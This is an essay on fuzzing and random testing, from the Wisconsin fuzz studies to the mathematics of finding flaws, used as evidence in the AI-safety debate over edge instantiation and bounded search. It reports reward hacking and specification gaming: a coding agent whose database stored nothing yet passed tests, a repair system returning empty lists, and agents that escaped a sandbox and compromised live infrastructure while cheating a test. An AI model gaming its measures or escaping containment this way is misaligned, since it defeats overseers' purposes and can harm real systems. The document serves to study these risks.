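# Fuzzing and random testing as evidence that cheap search finds edge cases

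## The argument and the terms it uses

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. Most of these inputs are close to garbage, yet the method has found faults in widely used programs since 1990. In the survey *Fuzzing*, Godefroid (2020) reports that it has found thousands of security vulnerabilities in software that processes documents, images, video, network packets and web pages. Microsoft requires fuzzing wherever its products accept untrusted data.

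A trivial input can trigger a serious bug. PyTorch is a software library that researchers use to build neural networks, and PixelShuffle, one of its commonly used functions, rearranges image data. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023) reports that a test program crashed when it gave PixelShuffle a tensor (a grid of numbers) whose shape had a zero in it and then tried to compute a gradient. PyTorch's developers marked the bug as high priority and fixed it immediately. The testing tool, FuzzGPT, writes its test programs with a language model, so this was not the crudest kind of search, but trying a zero takes little ingenuity.

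Software testers have spent decades collecting evidence on how much search it takes to find what designers missed. This evidence bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers predict that a capable AI system will carry out its instructions by choosing bizarre options that nobody had in mind. Others answer that real systems search far too little to find such options. That answer seems less reassuring if search that takes little computation finds what software designers missed.

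### Words from software testing

An *input* is whatever a program receives from outside, such as a file, a typed command or a network packet. A *fuzzer* is a program that makes inputs, runs the software under test on each one and records what happens. Godefroid gives a working fuzzer in eleven lines. It takes a well-formed file, overwrites a few randomly chosen positions with random values, runs the application on the result and reports a bug if the application crashes. It repeats this as many times as the user likes. The fuzzer alters at most about one byte in a thousand, because an application quickly rejects a file that is scrambled throughout, while a file that is almost right gets past the early checks and into the code that handles odd cases.

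A *crash* is an abrupt halt, for instance after a program tries to read memory that does not belong to it. Crashes are convenient for testers because anyone can recognize one without knowing the correct output. Many failures are less obvious. FuzzGPT also found a bug in TensorFlow, another neural-network library, in which changing an array silently changed a supposedly separate copy of it. The program kept running, but Google's security team confirmed the bug as a vulnerability. To catch such bugs, a tester needs an *oracle*, a rule for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. The easiest oracle to apply is checking whether the program crashed.

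An *edge case* is an input that a system's designers did not have in mind and on which the system behaves in a way they did not intend. The term also applies to choices. An AI agent is a system that selects actions to pursue a goal, and its *option space* is the set of all actions or plans open to it in a task. For an agent that writes software, the option space contains every program it could write. An edge case in an option space is a plan that meets the stated goal in a way that the people who stated it did not foresee.

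The same move can be an option for one program and an input to another. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, played on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that one entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which encoded moves in a way that allowed a very broad range of coordinates. According to CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, the bot evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

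### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Edge instantiation is the predicted tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal through a bizarre, extreme option that the people who set the goal did not intend. Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesizes in *Edge instantiation* that, for most goals people might write down or teach to an advanced agent, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the solution space and looks to humans like a weird extreme.

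Yudkowsky's example borrows from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets of water in mind, and the agent floods the workplace. In the naive version, the goal awards more points for more water. Designers who anticipate this problem might instead award one point for a cauldron with at least four buckets in it, and nothing for any more. The agent may still calculate that building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. It would then prefer this extreme plan, because the probability of earning the point can still rise even though the score is capped.

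This result depends on maximization as well as ambiguity. An agent that picked at random among all the things that count as "filling the cauldron" would surprise its owners now and then, but one that picks the highest-scoring option does so systematically. This is because maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values, an observation Yudkowsky credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

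Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that forbidding a bad option tends to fail in a predictable way, because the optimizer moves to the closest option still allowed. The article imagines an AI with the goal of human happiness that begins to plan how to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize all known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize machines giving people drugs, and it considers paying humans to do it. The article limits its prediction to cases where a search can find a substitute that serves the same goal and the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes. Ordinary tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, since a designer can check every square.

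Something like this has happened on a small scale. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physicists who used an evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which their energy model failed to rule out. They patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then gave up on the collaboration. Patches can work, though. The same collection describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output was in order. Its users tightened such tests and eventually got properly repaired programs.

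Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the Arbital article that people are unlikely ever to build a system that maximizes something and rules out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". His objection is about the kind of system Arbital imagines, whereas the objection relevant here is about how much searching a system does.

### The bounded-search objection

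Edge instantiation is a claim about the maximum, the best-scoring option in the whole option space, and no real system examines every option in an interesting space. A hundred-word plan drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^470 forms. A machine that had compared a billion plans a second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10^27 of them. An agent that compares ten plans, or even ten million, therefore has almost no chance of finding the option at the far edge of the space by luck.

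Agents also don't draw their candidates evenly from the space of possible plans. A language model trained on human writing mostly proposes what a person might propose. It compares a few of these suggestions, takes the one that looks best and stops. It never considers flooding the workplace, even though that may well outscore four buckets of water. Comparing fewer options also reduces a statistical error. The highest-rated of many options tends to be overrated, and the effect grows with the number compared. With few candidates, all of an ordinary kind, the errors stay small. Patches should also hold better, as they eventually did with GenProg, because a weak search may never reach the next loophole.

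The objection is that edge cases exist but no realistic amount of search would reach them, so edge instantiation describes an idealized optimizer and has little bearing on the systems people build. Yudkowsky grants part of this, calling the problem "much less severe for nonadvanced agents".

### The reply from fuzzing

Fuzzers are bounded searchers as well. A file of ten kilobytes can take more than 10^24,000 forms, and a fuzzer that tries a billion of them has covered essentially nothing. If the size of the space settled the matter, fuzzing would not work. What counts is how much of the space leads to a failure, and whether anything along the way points to it. This gives the reply its shape:

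1. Crude, bounded search routinely finds failures in complex software.
2. It does so because failures are common enough, or well enough signposted, for a cheap search to reach them.
3. The goals and rules that people give to AI agents resemble software in this respect.
4. Agents search their options at least as effectively as fuzzers search inputs.
5. Agents will choose the loopholes they find.

The conclusion is that limited search does not keep agents away from edge cases. Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion, that the chosen options will be extreme or catastrophic, needs a further premise:

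6. The loopholes within reach of a limited search include severe ones, and agents will choose those too.

These premises are a reconstruction, as no author is known to have set out the whole argument, although several have published parts of it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* groups cases under the heading "unintended debugging", in which evolutionary search exposed faults in simulators by exploiting them. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes doing this on purpose with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The essay *Reward Hacking as a Feature* (2026) compares such agents with fuzzers and recommends the agents as the better tool for attacks that take several steps. All three treat the exploiting agent mainly as a useful tester, and none uses the success of fuzzing to argue that the bounded-search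 objection is weak.

Premise 1 is well documented, beginning with the experiments at the University of Wisconsin that crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix utilities tested in 1990. Premise 2 explains these results in one of two ways, which differ in what a searcher needs. If failures are common, the searcher only needs to keep trying. If they are rare but there are signs leading to them, the searcher also needs feedback that shows when it is getting closer, which an agent may or may not have.

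The analogy depends on premise 3. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the fullest case for it in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, though without drawing on fuzzing. Written requirements only approximate what people want, which leaves a "requirement gap", and the test environment only approximates the world, which leaves a "model gap". The paper describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's program raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them when asked for them. No requirement stated that a store must keep what its clients give it, because hardly anyone would think to write that down. Even a perfect proof that the program met its requirements under the test conditions would have left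 both gaps open.

The resemblance is almost exact when software awards the rewards used to train a language model. Developers now train many models this way, using programs that check a mathematical answer or run some code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes such checkers. Ray built deliberately faulty checkers alongside strict ones, then ran a simple search that drew answers from a fixed pool of templates and could see only the reward. With the faulty mathematics checker, the search found a wrong answer that earned the reward within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. It found none with the strict checkers. This is the closest published work to the argument above, but Ray planted the faults, and so high a rate implies that exploits made up much of the pool. The experiment therefore shows how quickly search finds an easily reached loophole,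 but not how often real checkers have one. In a separate trial of existing tools, an open-source checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter rules counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value somewhere in the text but did not mark it as the final answer.

The comparison in premise 4 is harder to define, because a fuzzer tries a huge number of inputs with little information about what they mean, while an agent tries far fewer options with a good deal of knowledge. "Effectively" therefore has to refer to what each finds for its effort. The two kinds of search can also be combined. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, 2018) treats fuzzing as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the fuzzer learns which changes to an input earn the most reward. In preliminary tests, this fuzzer could outperform a random one.

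Premise 5 has no counterpart in software testing, because a fuzzer is built to report failures, whereas an agent that notices a loophole could leave it alone. *Loophole exploitation*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well on a task's measure while defeating the task's purpose. DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 accounts of surprising behavior in modern systems, many of them loophole exploits. These collections of striking cases show that agents sometimes exploit loopholes, but not how often.

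Alignment researchers disagree about whether agents should be expected to search for mistakes in their own measure of value. In an online debate titled *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant holds that any agent searching for plans with a high value is, in effect, searching for such mistakes, since they can score very high. Another replies that this is only one of many directions the search could take. An agent that has learned to value diamonds has reason to study geology, but no particular reason to look for fake diamonds that would fool it. Premise 5 would hold easily if the search tends toward loopholes, but would need separate evidence if loopholes merely exist somewhere in the space being searched.

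Severity, the subject of premise 6, has a rough parallel in software. Godefroid distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a programming error, from an exploit, which is code that triggers the error and uses it to someone's advantage. Most of the loopholes described so far are relatively harmless, such as an empty list or a database that stores nothing. But Krentsel and colleagues also cite an incident of July 2026 in which agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them), reached the internet and compromised live infrastructure.

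## Random input without feedback: the Wisconsin experiments, 1990 to 2020

Much of the evidence that crude search finds failures comes from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where the computer scientist Barton Miller and successive groups of students fed random input to ordinary programs. They used blind random testing, in which the result of one run does not influence the next input, so their results show how far a search can get without feedback.

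Miller got the idea for fuzz testing during a thunderstorm in the fall of 1988. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), he had dialed in to his office computer from home, and the storm put noise on the telephone line. His modem had no error correction, so garbage characters kept appearing among the ones he typed. Programmers of the time were used to this, but Miller was surprised that the garbage crashed programs, including text editors and network utilities.

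Miller offered the puzzle as a project in his graduate class on operating systems. Three teams tried it, and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded. Testing experts had a low opinion of random inputs. Miller, Cooksey and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, quote a textbook that calls them "at best, an inefficient and ad hoc approach to testing". One reviewer of the first paper suggested that Miller leave computer science. A different journal published the paper in 1990.

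### The first study

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, describe two tools. The first, called fuzz, produces a stream of random characters. The second feeds that stream to text editors and similar programs that require input from a terminal, as if someone were typing it. The team used twelve kinds of stream, combining three lengths (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 characters) with four character sets (printable characters or all characters, each with or without the zero byte). They cut the streams into lines for interactive programs.

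A program failed if it crashed or hung, for instance by looping forever. Otherwise it passed, even if its output was wrong. The Wisconsin textbook includes the example of a Java compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which would count as working correctly. This standard also misses memory errors that have no visible effect, which testers later learned to detect with sanitizers.

The team tested 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, though on the seventh they ran only csh, a command shell. On the other six, between a quarter and a third of the programs failed:

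| System | Programs tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC VAX (4.3BSD) | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun (SunOS) | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP (4.3BSD) | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| Intel 386 (SCO Xenix) | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| IBM PS/2 (AIX 1.1) | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent (Dynix) | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

IBM's AIX, a commercial product that had already gone through testing, did about as badly as the other systems. Miller and colleagues concluded that random input finds errors that traditional testing tends to miss.

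The Wisconsin researchers traced the failures to their causes, most of which were mundane. Many programs copied input into a fixed amount of memory without checking whether it fit. The sorting tool tsort, for example, set aside 50 characters for each of two words but accepted words of any length. The programs ftp and telnet crashed because they used gets, a C function that cannot limit how much it reads and that the Internet worm of 1988 had also exploited to enter many machines. The debugger adb read until the end of a line without checking whether the file had ended first. The unit converter units caught each arithmetic error, counted it and returned to the same faulty calculation, so it looped forever. In each case, random characters violated a programmer's assumption about the input or about what would happen after an error.

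Users were already running into bugs like these. When the team surveyed people in its own department, all but one respondent had encountered bugs they never reported, and about two-thirds of those bugs were serious. Working around a crash was usually quicker than finding its cause.

### Chance finds a flaw and understanding extends it

One failure in csh shows the difference between finding a flaw by chance and knowing how it works. Random testing produced the string `!o%8f`, which crashed the VAX version of the shell. In csh, an exclamation mark recalls an earlier command, so the string means "repeat the last command that began with o%8f". No such command existed, so the shell composed the error message "o%8f: Event not found." and passed it to printf, C's standard printing function.

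This was the mistake, because printf treats a percent sign in its first argument as the start of a formatting instruction, and `%8f` means "print a decimal number in a space eight characters wide". No number had been supplied, and the shell crashed when printf tried to read one.

Once the team understood this, they wrote a second string, `!o%888888888f`, by hand. It follows the same path through the code but makes printf fill a field 888,888,888 characters wide. Most versions of csh hung, printing blanks. This was the only failure in the study that automatic testing had not produced.

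A random stream of the 95 printable characters produces the five characters of the first string at any given position about once in 7.7 billion tries. The flaw was easier to find than that, because many other strings with an exclamation mark, a percent sign and a suitable letter take the same path, and any of them that crashed the shell would have exposed it. The second string must have a long run of digits in the right place, so random testing would have taken far longer to find it, though someone who knew what the digits meant could write it directly.

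The csh flaw was also more serious than a crash suggests. *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), in which the security company Trail of Bits reran the early experiments, describes it as a format string vulnerability, a type of flaw that attackers did not widely exploit until years after the original tests.

### The 1995 repeat and its null results

In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues tested more than 80 utilities on nine systems, using the old random streams and some new ones. Failure rates on the seven commercial systems ranged from 15% to 43%. The rates were lower for free software, at 9% on Linux (5 of 55 programs) and 6% among the GNU tools (3 of 47). Failure rates had fallen on three commercial systems from the first study, from 29% to 23% on SunOS, from 33% to 18% on HP's system and from 24% to 20% on AIX.

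About 40% of the bugs the team reported in 1990 were still there, unchanged. The team had published the tools, the random input streams and the faulty lines of code, so vendors could have found and fixed these bugs with almost no effort.

The team also tested new targets, some of which did not crash. Random data crashed none of the network services on three systems, and the team could not crash the X server, which manages windows on a UNIX screen. Miller and colleagues attributed this to the attention vendors gave such basic components. Shallow testing may also be part of the explanation, since the server received only random or garbled messages, which programs tend to reject early.

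The Wisconsin team also tested 38 applications that run in windows. When the input ranged from pure garbage to valid input, 22 of them failed (58%). With only legal keystrokes and mouse actions, 10 failed (26%), and any user could have caused those failures by accident. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) recall in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* that unstructured input mostly tested the code that decodes messages, while input with more valid structure reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs.

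In another experiment, the Wisconsin researchers left the input alone and made the function that allocates memory sometimes report that none was left. Of 53 programs, 25 crashed, nearly always because they used the function's result without checking it.

### Windows and the Mac

In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications* (2000), Forrester and Miller gave 33 Windows applications streams of 25,000 random but valid keyboard and mouse events. This crashed 21% of them and hung another 24%. They also sent the applications random Windows messages, the internal notices that tell a program about events such as a mouse click. With 500,000 messages per run, 82% of the applications failed under one delivery method and 97% under another, and every application failed under at least one of the two.

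Forrester and Miller chose these quantities after preliminary tests, in which any application that was going to fail appeared to do so within that many events. This is sensible for a survey, but it misses flaws that take more events to trigger.

Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing In The Year 2000* (2019) tested the same tool on Windows 10 nineteen years later. Its random messages crashed or froze 26 of 28 applications, even though a bug restricted the tool to a small fraction of the possible message values. These failures matter little for security, because nobody can send such messages over a network.

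In 2006, Miller and colleagues tested programs on Apple's Mac OS X. Only 10 of 135 command-line programs failed (7%), compared with 22 of 30 graphical ones (73%). With valid input, the failure rate of graphical programs had risen from 26% on UNIX to 45% on Windows and 73% on the Mac. Each study tested a different platform, so nobody can tell whether the platform or the passage of time made the difference, according to the later Wisconsin textbook.

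### The 2020 repeat

By 2020 fuzzing was standard practice in much of the software industry, but Miller and colleagues found that their original method still caused failures in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%).

Some of these failures needed very little input. The parser generator `bison` hung on a file that contained a single carriage return. The search tool `look` hung on any file that began with a zero byte, because of a bug that had probably been there since 2004. Several other bugs dated from 1994.

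Programmers had learned to avoid some earlier mistakes. The team no longer found crashes from division by zero, signed characters or dangerous input functions such as gets. Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again, but for new reasons. Careless use of memory was still common, and unchecked return values had become more common. A new type of failure came from long loops that kept track of so many conditions that they could mishandle an unusual sequence of characters.

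"The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing" (2020) says that things have "not gotten better", comparing its results with failure rates of 9% for Linux in 1995 and 7% for the Mac in 2006. But the 2020 test was also harder. Its largest inputs held about 100 million characters, a thousand times the old limit, and nine utilities failed only on inputs above that limit. Three of the nine failures on Linux were among these. Without them, the Linux failure rate would fall from 12% to 8% (6 of 74), slightly below the 1995 figure.

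Trail of Bits had used the original tool and inputs, and found far fewer failures than the Wisconsin team. On Ubuntu 18.04, which both teams tested, only 2 of 81 programs failed. This suggests that the programs have improved since 1995, but it may overstate how much. The old inputs had been public for decades, so developers could have fixed the specific bugs they trigger.

Miller and colleagues also tested whether a safer programming language reduces failures. Most of the utilities are written in C, which allows a program to write past the end of an array. Rust is designed to prevent such errors. The team tested 14 utilities that an open-source project had rewritten in Rust. None crashed, but three hung, whereas only one of the 14 standard versions failed. At least two of the three hangs were due to slow algorithms. The Rust version of ptx, an indexing tool, would have needed an estimated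 155 hours to process one line of 93 million characters. The team also counted slow C programs as hung, including a calculator that finished after six hours. They did not draw a general comparison between the languages because they had tested so few programs.

The Rust tools later became the default in Ubuntu 25.10, and an outside security audit then found 113 issues, most of which the developers have fixed (Ubuntu, *An update on rust-coreutils*, 2026). Of these, 44 received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws (Funk, *uutils coreutils CVEs*, 2026). Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older versions of cp, mv and rm, which copy, move and delete files, because the Rust versions contained race conditions. These flaws let an attacker swap a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Random characters would be very unlikely to reveal such a flaw, since the program neither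 crashes nor hangs. The Wisconsin team had also left cp out of its tests, because it does so little with its input.

### What the percentages measure

A failure rate of 25% means that a quarter of the programs failed on at least one of the streams they received, not that a random input has a 25% chance of crashing a program. A program that crashed on one stream counts the same as one that crashed on every stream. The same rate could therefore arise if a quarter of programs had flaws that almost any stream triggers, or if all of them had flaws that few streams trigger. A single stream can also test a program many times. A hundred thousand characters sent to a shell can contain hundreds of separate commands, and one of them may be enough to crash it.

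Confusing failure rates per program with failure rates per test run leads to false comparisons. In their 2006 paper, Miller and colleagues report that another group tested Windows NT command-line utilities and found a failure rate below 1%, much better than UNIX. But that group tested nine programs, so a single failing program would have made the rate 11%. Unless the rate was zero, it must count something else, presumably individual test runs, and so it can't be compared with the 25% to 33% of programs that failed in the first study.

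The share of programs that fail also depends on which ones the testers pick. The 7% for the Mac combines two groups. Of the 54 programs that the team had also tested on Linux in 1995, six failed, or 11%. Of the 81 that they added, four failed, or 5%. The improvement in SunOS between 1990 and 1995 also partly depends on such choices. The 1995 paper gives the earlier result as 22 of 77 programs, or 29%, while the first study reported 21 of 83, or 25%. The drop to 23% is six percentage points from 29%, but only two from 25%.

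The number of failing programs also does not equal the number of flaws. A program with ten flaws counts once, and the flaw that crashes it first can hide the other nine until someone fixes it. One flaw in shared code can also crash many programs. In 2020, the file-transfer program ftp and the shell sh crashed on identical input because both used the same faulty library for editing command lines. Trail of Bits traced a crash in several unrelated Windows applications to Windows itself, and the message that triggered it also crashed a sample program that only displayed "Hello World".

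The share of programs that failed is still useful for the argument about bounded search, because a searcher who wants any failure at all needs only one. In the Wisconsin experiments, a few dozen streams of random input were often enough to find one. These failures cannot have come from flaws that only one stream in a million would trigger, unless each failing program had an enormous number of such flaws. The studies did not measure the failure probability of individual flaws, which is needed to estimate how much searching it takes to find a particular one.

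## How the size of a flaw and the number of trials set the chance of finding it

The failure probability of a flaw, written p, is the chance that one generated input triggers it. This probability and the number of trials determine how likely a blind search is to find the flaw.

Suppose a fuzzer draws every input independently from the same source. One input misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. Two inputs both miss it with probability (1 − p)^2, and n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

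1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of finding the flaw in n trials is roughly 1 − e^(−pn). The product pn is the expected number of hits. A flaw that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many trials for the same chance of discovery.

A fuzzer that runs a program 1,000 times a second completes 21.6 million trials in six hours. If one input in ten million triggers a flaw (p = 10^−7), the expected number of hits is 2.16, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.16), or about 88%. With fifty trials, the chance would be about five in a million.

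| Failure probability p | Chance in 50 trials | Chance in 21.6 million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0005% | 88% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000005% | 2.1% |

Discovery goes from unlikely to almost certain fairly abruptly. For a fixed number of trials, multiplying p by about 60 raises the chance of discovery from 5% to 95%.

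Small flaws also add up. If a program has a thousand flaws, each with a p of 10^−7, and no input triggers more than one of them, then one input in 10,000 triggers a flaw. Fifty trials would find a flaw in about one in 200 such programs.

The formula fails when inputs depend on one another. For example, a control system may read a temperature that changes only slightly between readings. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, by Bishop, shows that if the input moves in small random steps, the probability of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows. The input has probably drifted away from the values that trigger the failure, so even a large flaw can stay hidden for a long time.

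### What a run without failures rules out

If p were large, a long run without failures would be unlikely. Setting the chance of such a run, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives the general form of this expression as an exact upper confidence bound. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who sees no failure in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

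Six hours without a failure put p below 1.4 × 10^−7. The flaw in the example could still be present, since a six-hour run misses it 12% of the time. A program that ran a billion times a day could also still fail about 140 times daily if users' inputs resembled the fuzzer's. Fifty trials without a failure only put p below about 6%.

The bound applies to all flaws combined, but only to failures the oracle can detect. Fuzzing that checks only for crashes doesn't bound how often a program returns a wrong answer without crashing.

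### Why "rare" depends on the generator

The value of p depends on both the flaw and how the fuzzer generates inputs. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, give the example of code that runs only if a certain variable equals 780234. If the variable has 32 bits and the generator is equally likely to pick any value, p is about 1 in 4.3 billion, and six hours of testing have a 0.5% chance of reaching the code. If the generator picks only whole numbers below a million, p is 1 in a million, and the same six hours will almost certainly reach it. A generator that copies constants from the program into its inputs might need only a few hundred trials.

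Some of the testing literature leaves out p's dependence on the input generator. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines a program's failure rate as the proportion of all possible inputs that cause failure, and treats it as fixed before testing begins. That proportion equals p only if the generator draws every possible input with equal probability. Böhme and Paul doubt that any existing generator does this, since generators may favor small inputs or build new inputs from earlier ones. Drawing inputs evenly would often be a bad idea, because programs that expect a structured format reject almost every random string.

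Users' inputs have yet another distribution. Chen and colleagues point out that developers of new software often do not know this distribution, and that it can change over time and differ between users. A flaw that users almost never trigger may therefore be easy for a fuzzer to find, and the reverse can also happen.

To match the fuzzer's 88% chance, a searcher with only 50 tries would need about a 4.2% chance of success on each, more than 400,000 times the fuzzer's p. Knowledge can make that much difference, as it did when the Wisconsin team wrote the string that hung csh by hand.

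### When crude search beats careful search

A search's rate of success is p, the chance that a single trial triggers the flaw, multiplied by the number of trials per second. A careful method that runs ten tests a second therefore needs a p 100 times higher to match a fuzzer that runs 1,000. Researchers have long disagreed about how much careful selection of tests helps.

Researchers mostly compared random testing with partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. For a program that classifies triangles by side length, the classes might be equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles, and lengths that form no triangle. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute over random testing to two books from the late 1970s. One called it probably the poorest method of designing tests, while the other recommended it for a program's final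 testing.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulations and experiments to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests each class. With the same number of tests, partition testing found failures only slightly more often. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, thought this counterintuitive and varied the simulation to see whether the result would hold. One of the original set-ups had 25 classes, each with a 2% chance of being a bad class. More than 98% of inputs failed in a bad class, and fewer than 5% failed in any other. It took 32 random tests to match 25 partition tests, one from each class. Random testing therefore takes less effort for the same result if defining the classes adds more than 28% to the effort of each test. When Hamlet and Taylor changed the number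 of classes and their failure rates, random testing was still at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

The discovery formula helps explain why the gap is so small. Suppose the inputs fall into k equally large classes, and every input in one class fails while all other inputs work. Testing one input from each class is certain to find the flaw. A random input finds it with probability p = 1/k, so k random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 63% as k grows. Tripling the number of random tests raises this to 95%.

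Careful selection helps most when the tester has some idea where the failures are. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures can occur. In one of their experiments, 24 classes were hidden, and a single exposed class kept the overall failure rate constant. When that overall rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was significantly better if the chance was 0.1%. Hamlet and Taylor also consider partition testing the only way to attack catastrophic failures that are too rare to show up before it is too late, because testers can design classes specifically to look for them.

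Badly chosen classes can make partition testing worse than random testing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible inputs fail, and a tester puts 10 harmless inputs in one class and the other 990 in a second. One test from each class finds a failure about 1% of the time, while two random tests find one about 2% of the time. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined what affects how well partition testing works. According to Chen and colleagues, this was the first formal analysis of the problem, and it showed that partition testing does well when some class has a high density of failing inputs.

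Chen and Yu later proved that partition testing is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing, wherever the failures lie, only if the tester samples each class in proportion to its size. In a trial on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of this method beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and by up to 27%. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) also defends partition testing and disputes some earlier conclusions against it.

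### How much slower a careful method can afford to be

Most of these studies gave both methods the same number of tests. Böhme and Paul compare them by time instead. In their model, a program has a finite number of possible inputs and always behaves the same way on the same input. The inputs fall into k classes, and in each class either every input reveals the same error or none reveals an error. The tester does not know which classes contain errors.

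Random testing picks inputs uniformly from all possible inputs, takes one unit of time per test and often returns to classes it has already sampled. The systematic method picks a new class at random each time and tests one input from it. But each of its tests takes c units of time because it must first analyze the program. No real method can identify the classes perfectly, so the model favors systematic testing.

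Böhme and Paul measure progress by x, the share of all inputs that belong to classes already sampled. On average, the systematic method progresses at a steady rate, while random testing starts quickly and then slows down. With 100 equal classes and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, compared with 40% for the systematic method. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and the systematic method leads after that.

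For values of x from about 63% upward, Böhme and Paul show that random testing is expected to reach x first if c exceeds

1/(ex − ex^2), or equivalently 1/(e·x(1 − x))

At x = 0.9, this is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic method that needs more than 41 milliseconds per test will take longer on average than random testing to cover 90% of the inputs, whatever the sizes of the classes.

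The bound also has a short derivation. After n random tests, a class that holds a share q of the inputs remains unsampled with probability at most e^(−qn). It therefore adds at most q·e^(−qn) to the expected unsampled share, which peaks at 1/(en) when q = 1/n. With k classes, the expected unsampled share is at most k/(en), so random testing is expected to reach x by n = k/(e(1 − x)). The systematic method is expected to reach x at time xkc. Setting the two times equal gives the bound.

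This is the worst case for random testing, which usually needs a smaller speed advantage. If all classes are the same size, the methods break even when c is about −ln(1 − x)/x. At x = 0.9 this is 2.6, or 26 milliseconds against random testing's 10. At x = 0.99 the general bound is 37, but the break-even value of c never exceeded 7 in simulations with four distributions of class sizes.

Tests can cover most inputs and still miss most errors, because errors can lie in very small classes of inputs. In one simulation, a few of the 1,000 classes were huge and most were tiny. Twenty classes contained errors, and small classes were more likely to contain them. Random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many.

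Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random testing and switching once the expected wait for a new class exceeds c. With classes of equal size and c = 10, the switch comes after random testing has sampled 90% of them. Their bound also assumes that the systematic method chooses new classes at random, so it does not apply to a searcher who can tell which classes are likely to fail and tests those first.

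### Why flaws in huge input spaces can be easy to hit

A huge input space does not necessarily make p small. A program that takes two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 999, has a million possible inputs. If it fails whenever both numbers are at least 900, the failing pairs form a square block that covers 1% of the inputs. If a programmer writes a + b ≥ 1000 instead of a + b ≥ 1010, the program fails whenever the sum is between 1000 and 1009, and the failing pairs form a diagonal strip that also covers about 1%. If the program fails only when a = 417 and b = 36, the failure is a single point and p is one in a million.

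If the program receives 18 more numbers that have no effect on the flaw, the number of possible inputs grows from 10^6 to 10^60. But the number of failing inputs grows by the same factor, so p stays the same for a generator that draws the numbers evenly.

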